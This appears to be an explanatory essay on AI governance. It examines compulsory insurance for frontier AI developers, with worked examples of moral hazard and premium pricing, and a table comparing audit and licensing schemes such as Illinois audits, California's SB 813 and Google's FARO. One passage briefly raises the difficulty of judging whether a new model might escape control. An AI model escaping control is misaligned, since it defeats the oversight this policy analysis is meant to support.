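An insurer that would have to pay for an AI disaster has its own reasons to check a developer's safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when those checks reduce harm more than the insurance increases it. Insurance can increase harm through moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will bear the loss. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research.

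To illustrate both effects with invented numbers, suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. It can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $20 million a year, while the expected damage is $100 million. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected damage but save the developer only $10 million, so the developer doesn't buy it.

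If the law made the developer insure the whole $100 billion, and the insurer offered a $50 million lower premium with the safeguard, the developer would buy the safeguard. But if the insurer couldn't tell whether the safeguard worked, it would charge the same premium either way. The developer would then save nothing by being careful, which is worse than having no insurance.

Insurance is therefore most useful where firms would otherwise take too little care and the insurer can judge their precautions. Trout gives several reasons why frontier developers may take too little care. They may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, they are racing for market share, and their founders may be overconfident. They also free-ride on safety research, which is expensive to start and also benefits rivals.

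Trout's remedy is a single specialised insurer for the major developers, preferably a mutual owned by its customers. An insurer covering all of them would benefit from a safety discovery whichever developer used it, so it would have a reason to pay for the research. The law would require cover only for catastrophes, and a developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without government intervention.

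Pricing is the main difficulty. If the yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the fair premium could be anything from $10 million to $1 billion. Experience would narrow this range slowly, because ten years without a disaster are 99 per cent likely if the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 and still 90 per cent likely if it is 1 in 100. An insurer that charged far too little could therefore look successful for a decade. Competing insurers may also underprice risks to win customers, which is an argument for having only one.

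Insurers may also be unwilling to cover enough of the damage. Thomas notes that the pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, half the damage needed to qualify as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. He adds that cyber insurers eventually improved their customers' security mainly by requiring old precautions, such as installing software updates promptly. An AI insurer could probably enforce basic security this way, but judging whether a new model might escape control would be much harder.

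### Who chooses the checker and who can stop a model

| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who chooses the checker? | Who can stop a model? | What if the state stops watching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | The private regulator, if the state gives it the power | Lenient regulators keep their licences |
| Illinois audits | Developer | Developer | Not the auditor | Audits continue, but bad results may have no consequences |
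| California's SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | Nobody under this law | Little changes, because audits are optional |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | Possibly a court, by injunction | Violations go unpunished |
| Google's FARO | Industry | Developer, for the yearly audit | Unclear | Company directors gain influence |
| Thomas's industry body | All members, through fees | Nobody, since there is one body | The body, or its supervisor through a court | Members can settle on weak rules |
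| Trout's compulsory insurance | Developer, through premiums | Nobody, if there is one insurer | The insurer, by refusing cover | The insurer still has money at risk, but developers may go uninsured |

Most of these arrangements let the developer choose its checker, as debt issuers chose their rating agencies before 2008. Licensing removes the worst candidates but doesn't stop a developer from picking the most lenient of the rest. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic has suggested assigning assessors at random and paying them from public or pooled funds. Random assignment would keep the expertise of private firms while removing most of their reason to please a particular developer. But it would weaken the competition that Clark and Hadfield were counting on to produce better methods, though a government could still give more work to the firms whose methods it found best.

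A legal duty to buy an audit or insurance stops developers from waiting for one another, but the government can still wait for the auditor. The Illinois law requires developers to act every year, but it only allows officials to read the reports and doesn't require them to respond. The federal draft comes closer to making both sides act because it would require CAISI to license verifiers and review their results. Thomas's industry body would too, if its supervisor used its veto.

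SB 813 mostly shifts the waiting to a third party. The state will decide which firms are qualified to check models, but those firms will have to wait for customers because developers don't have to hire them. The bill may still be useful preparation, because a later law could require every large developer to hire a firm from the state's list. Google's plan would move much of the work to a body that developers help run, at least until that body has its own standards and compulsory audits.

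Of these checkers, only insurers lose their own money when a model causes a disaster. That gives them a reason to keep checking after officials have lost interest, but only for losses up to the policy limit. The public would bear any losses beyond that limit that the developer couldn't pay, and the insurer would have no financial reason to prevent them.
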